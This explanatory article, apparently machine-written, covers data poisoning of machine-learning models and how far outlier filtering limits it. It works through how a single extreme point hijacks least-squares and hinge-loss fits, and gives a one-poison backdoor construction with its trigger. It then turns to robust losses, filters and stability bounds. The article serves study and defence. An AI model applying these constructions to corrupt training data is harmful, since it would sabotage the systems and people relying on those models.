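# How one extreme poisoned point can take over a trained model, and how much outlier filtering limits the damage

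## Training on data that strangers can add to

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds false or misleading examples to a machine learning system's training set, and the trained model then makes mistakes it would not otherwise have made. The attacker often doesn't need to break into anything. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) point out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that creating a user account can be enough to feed malicious data to a system that learns from its users. Spam filters learn from mail that spammers write, and malware classifiers learn from files that anyone can upload.

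According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first known poisoning attack took place in 2006 and targeted a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Two years later, researchers poisoned a spam filter with spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the retrained filter began to block legitimate mail. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and found that the number of malicious documents an attacker needs hardly changes as the training set grows from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments).

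A common defence is to remove unusual-looking examples before training. Researchers can determine fairly precisely how much this protects linear classifiers, which are among the simplest models in wide use, but much less precisely how much it protects neural networks.

### Learning by minimising average loss

Supervised learning starts from examples that each pair an input $x$ with a label $y$. In spam filtering, $x$ might be a list of word counts, one for each word in the vocabulary, and $y$ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. A linear classifier has one weight for each word, and training chooses these weights, which form the parameter vector $\theta$. To classify an email, the classifier multiplies each count by the matching weight and adds up the results. If the total, written $\theta^\top x$, is positive, it predicts spam.

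The usual rule for choosing a model is empirical risk minimisation. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* starts from the goal of finding the model with the lowest expected loss over the distribution that cases come from. Because that distribution is unknown, the learner can't compute the expected loss, and instead picks the parameters that minimise the average loss over its training examples. Least-squares regression and maximum likelihood estimation both work this way.

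A training sample can substitute for the world only to the extent that it resembles the world. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) states the standard assumption that each training example is drawn independently from the same distribution. Under that assumption, a larger sample is more likely to resemble the world. Poisoned points violate the assumption because somebody chose them, possibly after studying the other points. Gathering more data through the same open channel does not help if the attacker's contributions grow in proportion.

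The loss function sets the price of each mistake. For the classifiers in most of the work on filtering it is the hinge loss,

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = \max(0,\ 1 - y\,\theta^\top x).$$

For a spam email, $y = +1$. A score of 2 gives a loss of 0 because the email is on the correct side of the boundary and far enough from it. A score of 0.4 is also on the correct side but too close to the boundary, so the loss is 0.6. A score of −3 gives a loss of 4. The loss rises linearly without limit as the score gets worse, which is part of why a single extreme point can influence the model so much.

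A linear support vector machine, or SVM, is the linear classifier that minimises the average hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\ 1 - y_i\,\theta^\top x_i).$$

The penalty term is the regularisation, and $\lambda$ controls its strength. The penalty makes the learner less likely to give a few words enormous weights in order to fit a handful of odd training examples. Practitioners usually pick $\lambda$ by trying several values and testing each on data held back from training.

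Training loss is the average loss on the data the learner used, including any poisoned points. Test loss is the expected loss on fresh, clean examples, and test error is the share of such examples that the model misclassifies. The email with a score of 0.4 adds 0.6 to the total hinge loss but does not count as an error. A misclassified point always has a hinge loss of at least 1, so test error can never exceed test loss, and any upper bound on test loss also applies to test error. This is useful because the owner of a spam filter cares about error, but hinge loss is much easier to handle mathematically, since it is a convex function of the weights.

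### The poisoning game

Steinhardt and colleagues describe poisoning as a game between an attacker and a learner, which proceeds in a fixed order:

1. The world supplies $n$ clean points from the true distribution. They form the clean training set $D_c$.
2. The attacker studies $D_c$ and adds $\varepsilon n$ poisoned points of its choice, which form the set $D_p$.
3. The learner trains on everything, $D_c \cup D_p$, and pays the test loss of the model that results.

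The attacker tries to raise that test loss, and the learner tries to lower it. The attacker's budget is the poisoning fraction $\varepsilon$, the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean points. With 4,137 clean emails and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the attacker may add 124 emails. Some papers use a different denominator. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) divides by the number of all points, clean and poisoned, so an attack with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ here would count there as 23% poisoning. At 3% the two fractions are nearly equal.

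The attacker in this game knows the learner's algorithm and has seen all of the clean data, which is true of few real attackers. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, concede that it is generally unrealistic to assume the attacker knows the training data, but add that a real attacker could collect a substitute set from the same source. Steinhardt and colleagues cite the cryptographic principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy, and note that determined attackers can often reverse-engineer the details of a system. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, also give the attacker the test set.

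If a limit on the damage holds against an attacker who knows everything, it also holds against one who knows less. A successful attack with that much knowledge is weaker evidence. It shows that the damage is possible, but an outsider who has to guess might do much less.

The attacker in this game can add points but cannot alter or delete the clean ones. Steinhardt and colleagues justify this rule by noting that organisations constantly receive product reviews, user feedback and insurance claims from people they do not know, whereas changing an existing record would require breaking into the system. Biggio and colleagues make the same observation about malware collections. The rule leaves out some real threats, such as a dishonest employee or a compromised labelling contractor. NIST's definition of training data control, by contrast, covers modifying samples as well as inserting them.

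The attacker also chooses the label of each added point. This assumption fits a review site, where the same person writes the text and chooses the star rating. It fits malware classification less well because, as NIST notes, attackers can submit files but antivirus tools or other outside methods often supply the labels.

### Overall error, chosen inputs and backdoors

An attacker who raises the test loss makes the model worse for everybody. NIST calls this availability poisoning, and others call it indiscriminate poisoning. A targeted attack changes the model's predictions on only a few inputs that the attacker has picked, such as messages from one particular sender. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned examples carry a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and a label chosen by the attacker. The model learns to associate the two, so the attacker can later get that label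 by putting the patch on any image.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared an availability attack with a backdoor on the same models. They trained three standard classifiers, one of them a linear SVM, on 8,000 images of handwritten digits. When they gave 20% of the training images random wrong labels, the SVM's accuracy on clean test images fell from 84.0% to 79.1%. When they instead stamped a white square of 3 by 3 pixels on 20% of the images and labelled all of these as zeros, accuracy fell only to 82.9%, yet the SVM then read 99.6% of the stamped test images of other digits as zeros. Across all their models, poisoning rates and both of their datasets, the backdoor worked at least 96.7% of the time. (Both attacks altered existing training images, so neither fits the add-only game exactly.)

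An organisation that tracks its model's accuracy on trustworthy data will usually notice an availability attack, as NIST observes, but by then it has already trained the model and may have deployed it. A backdoor may not show up in accuracy figures, and *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) makes the same point about targeted attacks. The exact theory of filtering concerns availability attacks, because its central quantity is an average over the whole clean distribution. A bound on that average gives little assurance against a backdoor, because inputs that carry the trigger hardly ever occur in clean data, so a model with 1% test error can still misclassify every one of them.

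Random label flips are also a weak availability attack. Biggio and colleagues trained a linear SVM on 100 images to tell two digits apart, then added one mislabelled image and adjusted its pixels step by step in the direction that most increased the model's loss on separate validation data. In the runs they show, that image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Before the adjustment, the image amounted to one random label flip and did much less harm. Their learner had no defence and a very small training set, so these results show what an optimised point can do when conditions favour the attacker.

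### Training only on what lies inside a feasible set

A learner that cannot vet its contributors can still choose which of their contributions to use. The simplest way to formalise this is to fix a set $F$ of acceptable input-label pairs, the feasible set, and to ignore everything outside it:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\ L\big(\theta;\ (D_c \cup D_p) \cap F\big).$$

Here $L(\theta; S)$ is the training loss of the model $\theta$ on the set $S$, and $\hat\theta$ is the model the learner ends up with. The learner pools the clean and poisoned data, keeps the points that lie in $F$, and trains on those as usual. The filter consists of a detector, which scores how anomalous each point looks, and a threshold on that score. Together they set the boundary of $F$. Rules about valid input can also restrict $F$, for example that a word count must be a non-negative whole number.

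Koh and colleagues explain that a poisoned point that looks just like the clean data will hardly change the model, so an attacker has to place points that differ from the clean data, and a filter can remove such points. The filter doesn't need to distinguish malicious points from unusual clean ones, so it will remove some clean points too. Koh and colleagues set their thresholds to remove 5% of each class, and Steinhardt and colleagues give 30% as an example. But $F$ has to be large enough to contain most of the ordinary data, and the attacker can place points anywhere inside it.

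The idea of cleaning training data in this way comes from network security. *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) describes how to train detectors of abnormal network traffic on recordings that contain attacks and are far too large to check by hand. The researchers cut about 500 hours of traffic into slices of a few hours each and trained a small model on every slice. They then tested each packet against all the models and removed it from the training set if too many classed it as abnormal. The method relied on attacks being brief, so that any one attack would contaminate only a few slices. With the cleaned data, the average detection rate rose fivefold. The researchers recognised that a persistent or targeted attack would violate their assumption, and proposed that several sites pool their models of abnormal traffic to counter it.

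Biggio and colleagues extended poisoning to support vector machines four years later, and stronger attacks and new defences followed. Researchers mostly tested a defence by running known attacks against it, which left open whether a cleverer attack would get through. Steinhardt and colleagues instead used the feasible set to ask how much loss any attack could cause, given $F$ and $\varepsilon$. For a linear classifier with hinge loss, they could compute an approximate upper limit, and the same computation produced an attack that often came close to it.

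### Four benchmark datasets

Steinhardt and colleagues ran their experiments on four two-class problems, and Koh and colleagues used the same four a year later. The table below lists the dataset sizes and clean errors that Koh and colleagues report, where clean error is the error of a linear SVM trained without poisoned data. The last column gives the number of points an attacker may add at $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the largest budget in Koh and colleagues' experiments.

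| Dataset | Task | Clean training points ($n$) | Dimension ($d$) | Clean test error | Poisoned points at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | Handwritten 1 or 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | 390 |
| Dogfish | Photograph of a dog or a fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 54 |
| Enron | Spam or legitimate email | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 124 |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 750 |

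The dimension is the number of entries in each input. For MNIST-1-7 these are the pixels of a 28 by 28 image. For Dogfish they are features that a neural network, Inception-v3, computed from each photograph, so the linear SVM works on top of a network that somebody else has already trained. For the two text datasets they are word counts. (Steinhardt and colleagues give 5,166 words for Enron where Koh and colleagues give 5,116, a discrepancy too small to affect any result.)

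MNIST-1-7 has many more training points than dimensions, and a linear boundary separates its two classes easily. IMDB has more than three dimensions for every training point, and even a model trained on clean data misclassifies about one review in eight. Dogfish has only 600 test images, so its clean error of 1.3% is eight misclassified images, and a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point between two attacks on it means very little.

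## Checking whether one point can take over the fit

How far a single training point can move a model depends on the loss function and on how large the inputs can be. Small examples with one parameter show the mechanism and can be worked out by hand.

### Least squares and leverage

Suppose a learner fits a line through the origin, $y = \theta x$, to 100 clean points. Fifty lie at (1, 2) and fifty at (−1, −2), so the correct slope is 2. Least squares chooses the slope with the smallest sum of squared errors, which is

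$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

Each clean point adds 2 to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, which gives 200/100 = 2. An attacker now adds one point, (100, −300), which lies on a line of slope −3:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{200 - 30{,}000}{100 + 10{,}000} = -2.95.$$

One point out of 101 has reversed the sign of the slope and moved it almost exactly to the attacker's value. The fitted slope is an average of the individual slopes $y_i/x_i$, with weights $x_i^2$. The poisoned point is 100 times as far from the origin as a clean point, so it has 10,000 times the weight of a clean point and 99% of the total weight.

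Statisticians call this share the point's leverage. With several input features, it is $h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$, where the rows of $X$ are all the training inputs. It always lies between 0 and 1. Leverage depends only on the inputs, so a learner can calculate it before training and without the labels.

Searching for large errors after training would not expose this point, because the fitted line misses every label, clean or poisoned, by 4.95. If the poisoned point's input were slightly larger, its error would be the smallest in the dataset.

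Under squared loss, a point with an ordinary input can also take over the fit if its label is extreme. The point (1, −498) has a leverage of only 1/101, but it too produces a slope of −2.95.

### A loss that resists odd labels

A traditional remedy for odd labels is to minimise the sum of absolute errors instead of squared ones. For a line through the origin, that sum is

$$\sum_i |y_i - \theta x_i| = \sum_i |x_i|\,\left|\frac{y_i}{x_i} - \theta\right|,$$

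so the best slope is a weighted median of the individual slopes, with weights $|x_i|$. The point (1, −498) now has a weight of 1 against a combined weight of 100 for the clean points. The fitted slope stays at exactly 2, and it would stay there if the label were minus a billion.

The attacker can respond by moving the input. A point at (101, −303) has a weight of 101, more than all the clean points together, so the weighted median is −3. A slope of −3 gives a total absolute error of 500 (5 for each clean point), while a slope of 2 gives 505, all of it from the poisoned point. With an input of 99, the slope would have stayed at 2. Under absolute loss, the fit does not move until the poisoned point outweighs all the other points combined, whereas under squared loss it moves gradually towards the attacker's value.

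### Hinge loss

The same thing happens to a classifier. Take 100 clean points, half at $x = 1$ with label +1 and half at $x = -1$ with label −1, and a classifier that predicts the sign of $\theta x$. Any positive $\theta$ classifies them all correctly. The attacker adds one point at $x = -M$ with label +1, and the total hinge loss becomes

$$100\,\max(0,\ 1-\theta) + \max(0,\ 1 + M\theta).$$

Between $\theta = -1/M$ and $\theta = 1$, both terms are active and the total loss is $101 + (M - 100)\theta$. If $M$ is below 100, this falls as $\theta$ rises, so the best value is $\theta = 1$, the same as without poisoning. If $M$ is above 100, it rises with $\theta$, so the best value is $\theta = -1/M$. The loss increases in both directions outside this interval. The poisoned point therefore has no effect on the classifier until $M$ reaches 100, and beyond that the classifier gets every clean point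 wrong.

At $M = 200$ the learned weight is −0.005 and the test error is 100%, but the average hinge loss on clean points is only 1.005. A model that always gave a score of 0 would have nearly the same loss, 1.

Many classifiers have an intercept, a constant added to every score. If this learner has one, the best solution for $M$ above 99 is a weight of 0 and an intercept of 1. The classifier then labels everything positive and gets half the clean points wrong instead of all of them.

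### Gradients, averages and the breakdown point

A point's pull on the fit is its gradient, the rate at which its loss changes as the parameters change. The gradient is the error multiplied by $x$ (up to a constant) for squared loss, plus or minus $x$ for absolute loss, and $-yx$ for hinge loss while the loss is above zero. All three grow with the size of the input. At the minimum, the gradients of all the points sum to zero, so one point can hold the fit in the wrong place only if its gradient is as large as the combined gradient of the others. In the hinge example, 100 clean points with gradients of length 1 balance one poisoned point at a distance of 100.

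Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove a general version for training spread over many machines. Each machine sends a gradient vector $V_i$ to a server, which combines them with fixed non-zero weights as $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$. An ordinary average is the case where every weight is $1/n$. Suppose machine $n$ is malicious and wants the result to be some vector $U$. It sends

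$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\right).$$

The server multiplies the malicious machine's vector by $\lambda_n$ and adds the other terms, which cancel and leave exactly $U$. Fixed weights prevent this only if the malicious machine's weight is zero, and the server would have to know which machine is malicious to set that weight. The attacker needs to know the other vectors to produce $U$ exactly, but without them it can still send a vector large enough to outweigh the rest.

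A malicious machine can send any gradient, but a training example's gradient has to come from an actual input and label. This hardly limits the attacker in least squares. To produce a gradient $g$ at a target model $\theta^*$, the attacker sets $x = g$ and $y = \theta^{*\top} x - 1$, so that the error is 1 and the gradient is $g$. In the regression example, the clean gradients at a slope of −3 add up to −500. The attacker cancels them by adding the point (500, −1501), which has a gradient of +500, and the fitted slope becomes exactly −3. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) applies the same principle to linear and logistic regression.

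The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of the data that an attacker must control to push the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean, this share is one point in $n$, which approaches zero as the dataset grows. If 100 sensors report a temperature of 20 degrees and one reports a million, the mean is about 9,921 degrees and the median is still 20. The median has a breakdown point of one half. Blanchard and colleagues note that it lies between two values from honest contributors whenever those contributors are the majority.

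Regression with absolute loss does not inherit the median's robustness. It computes a weighted median, and the attacker chooses the poisoned point's weight by choosing its input. Its breakdown point is therefore one point in $n$, as bad as that of least squares. The definition needs adjusting for classifiers, because a classifier can fail without its weights moving arbitrarily far. The hijacked hinge-loss classifier had a weight of only −0.005. A more useful measure is the number of points an attacker needs to make the classifier fail on a whole class.

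### Losses that stop counting distant points

Robust statistics offers several loss functions between these extremes. Loh (2015), in *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators*, compares three. The Huber loss is squared for errors up to a threshold $\xi$ and then rises in a straight line. It is convex, meaning that any local minimum is a global one, and its slope never exceeds $\xi$. The Cauchy loss rises more and more slowly as errors grow. Tukey's biweight loss stops rising altogether:

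$$\ell(r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\xi^2}{6}\left(1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{r^2}{\xi^2}\right)^3\right) & \text{if } |r| \le \xi,\\[2mm] \dfrac{\xi^2}{6} & \text{if } |r| > \xi, \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the error. Beyond $\xi$ the curve is flat, so a point with a larger error has a gradient of zero however large its input is.

The Huber loss does not solve the leverage problem. The slope of the loss is bounded, but the gradient is that slope multiplied by the input, so an extreme input can still make the gradient large. With $\xi = 1$, the point (101, −303) still brings the slope of the fitted line to −2.99.

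Tukey's loss does better on the same data. With $\xi = 4$, no point can add more than 16/6, or about 2.67, to the loss. A slope of 2 fits the clean points perfectly, so its total loss is the 2.67 from the poisoned point. A slope of −3 fits the poisoned point, but each of the 100 clean points then adds 2.67, for a total of about 267. The global minimum is therefore at 2, and moving the poisoned point further out does not change it.

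The drawback is that the loss is no longer convex. A slope of −3 is still a local minimum, because every clean point has an error of 5 there and so has no effect on the fit. Training that starts near −3 will stay there. Loh proposes first fitting a convex robust loss such as Huber's to find a good starting point, then switching to a non-convex one. On this data the first step ends at −2.99, so the second would settle at −3.

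Loh warns that losses of this kind are not robust to outlying inputs, and does not claim that the procedure handles this case on its own. The classical remedy is to give points with large inputs less weight. The Mallows estimator multiplies each point's loss by $\min(1,\ b/\|Bx\|)$, where the number $b$ and the matrix $B$ set the scale. With $b = B = 1$, the poisoned point gets a weight of 1/101, its gradient shrinks to the size of a clean point's, and even absolute loss gives a slope of 2. The Schweppe estimator instead dampens a point only when its error is large relative to its leverage, so clean points far from the rest keep more of their influence.

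Newer papers describe the benefits of non-convex losses more precisely. In *Robustness and Tractability for Non-convex M-estimators*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2019) study linear regression with a cap on the size of the weights. They prove that, with few outliers and enough data, there is with high probability only one point where training can settle, and it is close to the true parameters. This guarantee disappears as the share of outliers grows, so fitting becomes harder to compute as well as less accurate. In *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions*, Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues (2025) prove that Tukey's loss is better than Huber's on contaminated data when the numbers of points and dimensions are both very large. Both papers assume well-behaved inputs (Gaussian ones in the second), so their guarantees apply to an attacker who corrupts labels but not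 to one who adds a point at $x = 101$.

### What theory and experiment say about a single point

Steinhardt and colleagues justify filtering by arguing that a single poisoned point can sometimes change the model arbitrarily. They cite two papers for this claim, but the papers show rather different things.

*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) derives the size of the smallest training set that makes a learner produce a chosen model. For an SVM or logistic regression without an intercept, one example is enough to set the decision boundary. When an SVM is trained on only one example, its weights are a multiple of that example's input, so the boundary is perpendicular to that input. With an intercept, the minimum is two examples. The result shows how easily training data can control these models, but not that one point can outweigh thousands of clean ones, because the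 teacher in this setting chooses the whole training set.

In *Resilient Linear Classification*, Park, Weimer and Lee (2017) let an attacker replace the inputs of some training points and count how many replacements it takes to make the classifier misclassify an entire class of the original data. One replacement can be enough for any linear classifier with a convex loss, including SVMs and logistic regression. This is a worst case over datasets as well as attacks. For any class sizes, there is some dataset on which a single replacement is enough, but other datasets may take more. The analysis also sets no limit on how large the inputs can be.

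Park and colleagues then look at the 0–1 loss, which counts mistakes, so misclassifying a distant point adds no more to the loss than any other mistake. With 75 positive and 25 negative examples, the attacker has to replace at least 13 negatives, or 38 positives, or 25 points in total. The researchers add a rule that the classifier must get more than half of each class in the training data right, which removes the 25-point option. With that rule and one tampered negative example, their bound is that at most 8% of the negative class can end up on the wrong side. Minimizing this loss is computationally difficult because the learner has to decide for each training point whether to count it as a mistake. Park and colleagues do this with mixed-integer programming, which becomes slow on large datasets.

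Biggio and colleagues attacked an SVM by adding a single optimised image to its training data. On each of the three pairs of digits they tried, the image came to look like a blend of the two classes. A 7, for example, acquired a straighter lower stroke and began to resemble a 1. The attack therefore did not need an extremely distant point, because with only 100 training images, a moderately unusual one had considerable influence.

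They also ran into the problem of unlimited inputs. For a linear SVM, the error they were maximising kept growing as the poisoned point moved outwards, so they had to stop the search when the point had strayed too far from the training data. In a two-dimensional demonstration, they confined the point to a square, and the search ended in a corner. They then tried an SVM with a radial basis function kernel, which measures the similarity between two points as a number from 0 to 1 that decreases with distance. With this kernel, the search found a maximum at a moderate distance, because a point very far from the others has almost no similarity to them and so has little effect on how the model classifies them.

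### One-point backdoors

A poisoned point can also plant a backdoor without changing the model's accuracy. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) proves that one point is enough, even if the attacker has seen none of the training data. The attacker needs to know the number of clean points $n$, the largest length $R$ of any clean input, the training method and its regularisation, and a limit $B$ on the size of the model's scores.

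Their linear classifier minimises $\frac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + C\sum_i \ell_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the hinge loss on point $i$, so a larger $C$ means weaker regularisation. The argument has four steps:

1. The attacker picks a random direction and places a poisoned point $x_p$ at distance $r$ along it, with label +1. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly at right angles to every clean point. Let $\tau$ be a bound on the cosine of the angle between $x_p$ and any clean input.
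2. Suppose training ended with a model that gives $x_p$ a score below 1. The hinge loss on $x_p$ is then above zero, so the point is still pulling.
3. Measured along $x_p$, the total gradient is less than $1 + Cn\tau R r - Cr^2$. The middle term is the most that all the clean points together can contribute, and it grows in proportion to $r$. The poisoned point's own term grows with $r^2$.
4. If $r$ is large enough, the total is negative. But at a minimum the gradient must be zero, so the model cannot have been the result of training. The trained model therefore gives $x_p$ a score of at least 1.

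Solving for $r$ gives the required distance:

$$r > \frac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \frac{4}{C}}\right).$$

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds $Bx_p$ to any input. The clean input's score is at least $-B$, and the addition raises it by at least $B$, so the classifier always outputs +1.

With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the required distance is about $100R$, a hundred times the length of the longest clean input. Assuming $\tau = 0.1$ is more realistic in higher dimensions. In 2,048 dimensions, as in the Dogfish data, a random direction meets that limit for all 1,000 points more than 99% of the time. With the 784 pixels of a digit image, about five of the 1,000 points would exceed it, so the attacker would have to assume a larger $\tau$ and place the poisoned point farther away. The distance also grows in proportion to $n$, so more clean data makes the poisoned point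 easier to spot but doesn't make the attack impossible.

The required distance drops sharply if the attacker knows a direction in which every clean point is zero, such as a pixel that is always black. Only the regularisation then counteracts the poisoned point in that direction, so $r > 1/\sqrt{C}$ is enough. With $C = 1$, the point needs a length of just over 1. Peinemann and colleagues also prove that in this case the poisoned linear model makes exactly the same predictions on clean data as the clean model. When they added an always-zero feature to their datasets to check this, the two models' predictions on 100 test points agreed to two decimal places.

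A distant poisoned point does not always ruin a model. In the one-dimensional hinge example, the learner could fit the poisoned point only by getting the clean points wrong. In many dimensions, it can often fit both by putting a small weight on a direction that hardly affects the clean data. An attacker who wants to raise the overall error has to place the point where fitting it conflicts with fitting the clean data.

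The experiments covered seven datasets, including spam, phishing websites, handwritten digits and photographs. In the classification tasks, one poisoned point made the model assign the attacker's chosen label to every patched test input. Accuracy on clean inputs fell modestly in some cases and not noticeably in others. The poisoned points were also much smaller than the theory requires. On three of the datasets (Spambase, CIFAR-10 and Parkinsons), the poisoned point was no longer than the longest clean input. The patch at test time often had to be larger, about four times the longest clean input on CIFAR-10.

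Some of these experiments used neural networks, and the researchers extend the theorem to networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Their proof tracks the poisoned point's length and its angles to the clean points through the layers. The angles shrink from layer to layer, so the poisoned point gradually loses its separation from the clean data. For example, two inputs at right angles have a cosine of about 0.32 after one wide layer with random weights and about 0.49 after a second. The researchers show that a long enough point can still force the network to learn its label. The trigger works because multiplying the input to a ReLU network without intercepts by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. If the patch is large enough, the patched input is almost a scaled-up copy of $x_p$ and gets a positive score.

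The theorem for neural networks needs stronger assumptions than the one for linear models. The layers must be very wide, the weights must stay close to their random starting values during training, and the network must have no intercepts. Many practical networks meet none of these conditions, so for them the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

Peinemann and colleagues state that they did not study whether outlier filters would detect their points. Almost any filter would remove a point at $100R$. A point shorter than the longest clean input may or may not pass, because filters usually measure distance from the class average and remove some clean data too.

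### Checking a particular learner

Anyone running a learner can first check whether the input format limits a point's length. If each pixel lies between 0 and 1, a 28 by 28 image has a length of at most 28. One such image cannot outweigh the 13,007 clean images in MNIST-1-7, though the 390 that an attacker may add at $\varepsilon = 0.03$ could have a combined pull of nearly 11,000. Word counts have no upper limit, so an email that repeats one word 5,000 times is a valid input with a length of at least 5,000. Where the format sets no limit, the learner has to impose one by rescaling every input to the same length or by discarding points outside a feasible set, as a filter does.

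Preprocessing can undo a limit on input size. Many pipelines divide each feature by its standard deviation. If a word appears once in each of two emails out of 4,138, its standard deviation is about 0.022, so a single occurrence becomes a value of about 45 and gives the attacker high leverage from one rare word. It is therefore safer to check the size of the inputs after preprocessing, as they enter the loss.

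Directions in feature space that the clean data doesn't use deserve a separate check. Features that never vary in the clean data are easy to find and remove, but when a dataset has more dimensions than points, some combinations of features are also unused. IMDB has 89,527 dimensions and 25,000 clean training reviews, so the reviews have no component along at least 64,527 independent directions. Limiting the length of input vectors to that of the clean data doesn't protect these directions, because even a short poisoned point can take over the fit there.

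The loss function then determines whether limited inputs also mean limited gradients:

| Loss | Length of one point's gradient | What has to be limited |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | error × input length | inputs, labels and weights |
| Absolute | input length | inputs |
| Huber | at most $\xi$ × input length | inputs |
| Hinge | input length, or zero | inputs |
| Tukey | zero once the error exceeds $\xi$ | inputs, for points with small errors |

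Limiting gradients prevents a single point from taking over the model in a large dataset, but it doesn't protect against many poisoned points. *The poison of dimensionality* studies linear and logistic regression in which the learner clips each point's gradient to a maximum length or combines the gradients with a kind of multidimensional median. For suitably symmetric data, attackers can still set the model to anything they like if the ratio of poisoned to honest points is at least $13/\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the dimension. This ratio is 41% for 1,024 dimensions and 1.3% for a million. The theorem also requires a lot of honest data (about 87 billion points for a million dimensions), so it describes very large systems.

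Regularisation is a weaker safeguard than it may appear. In the one-dimensional hinge example, adding a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$ makes the learned weight smaller, but its sign still flips at $M = 100$ whatever the value of $\lambda$. The penalty doesn't change the sign in least squares either, because it appears only in the formula's denominator and the numerator determines the sign. Liu and Zhu show that for SVMs, one example fixes the boundary at any strength of regularisation, but teaching an exact weight vector $\theta^*$ takes at least $\lambda\|\theta^*\|^2$ examples (here $\lambda$ multiplies the penalty against a sum of losses, not an average). An example stops moving the weights once its score reaches 1, so a single example can produce only short weight vectors. Stronger regularisation does raise the size of the point that an attacker needs along an unused direction, from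 1 at $C = 1$ to 10 at $C = 0.01$.

A hard cap on the weights, $\|\theta\| \le \rho$, which Steinhardt and colleagues assume in their analysis, has similar limits. Under the cap, a clean input of length at most $R$ has a hinge loss of at most $1 + \rho R$, so the test loss stays finite. The cap does not limit the test error, because the hijacked weight of −0.005 satisfies any reasonable cap and still misclassifies everything.

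These checks leave some uncertainty about real data, where clean points partly cancel each other's gradients, so a much smaller poisoned point may be enough to take over the fit. A direct test is to train on data from a trusted source, add one point that lies along the learned weight vector but has the opposite label, and retrain. The tester repeats this with larger inputs, up to the largest the system would accept, and records the error on held-out clean data each time. A jump in the error shows that the learner is vulnerable to a single point. If the error stays flat, a better-chosen point might still succeed, and so might a few hundred ordinary-looking ones.

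## Choosing which points the learner will accept

With hinge loss, a point pulls on the fit in proportion to the length of its input. Excluding long inputs from the feasible set therefore limits each point's pull and, together with regularisation, limits how far an attacker can move the weights.

### How far accepted points can move the weights

Let $F(\theta)$ be the SVM's training objective on $n$ clean points: the average hinge loss plus the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$. Its minimum is at $\theta_c$. An attacker adds one point whose gradient is never longer than $G$, and the learner gives it the same weight, $1/n$, as each clean point. The minimum moves to $\theta_p$. Four steps limit the distance between the two:

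1. Because of the penalty, the gradient of $F$ changes by at least $\lambda$ times the distance between any two models.
2. At $\theta_c$, the gradient of $F$ is zero.
3. At $\theta_p$, the gradient of $F$ and the pull of the poisoned point cancel, so the gradient of $F$ is no longer than $G/n$.
4. The gradient of $F$ has therefore changed by at most $G/n$ between the two models, and they can be at most $G/(\lambda n)$ apart.

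If the attacker adds $\varepsilon n$ points, their combined pull is at most $\varepsilon G$. The two bounds are

$$\|\theta_p - \theta_c\| \le \frac{G}{\lambda n} \quad \text{for one point,} \qquad \|\theta_p - \theta_c\| \le \frac{\varepsilon G}{\lambda} \quad \text{for } \varepsilon n \text{ points.}$$

The argument comes from research on stability, meaning how little a learner's output changes when its training data changes. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) used stability to predict a model's error on new data. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009) contains the lemma behind the four steps and applies it to privacy. If one person's record barely changes the classifier, a little random noise can hide whether that record was in the training data. The lemma assumes a smooth loss, but the hinge loss has a corner where the score is exactly 1.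 Any slope between those on either side can serve as the gradient there, and none of these gradients is longer than the input, so the steps still work.

For hinge loss, $G$ is the length of the longest input that the filter accepts. If $n = 10{,}000$, $\lambda = 0.01$ and the length limit is 10, one poisoned point can move the weights by at most $10/(0.01 \times 10{,}000) = 0.1$. That changes the score of a clean input of length 10 by at most 1, so only inputs that previously scored between −1 and 1 could switch class.

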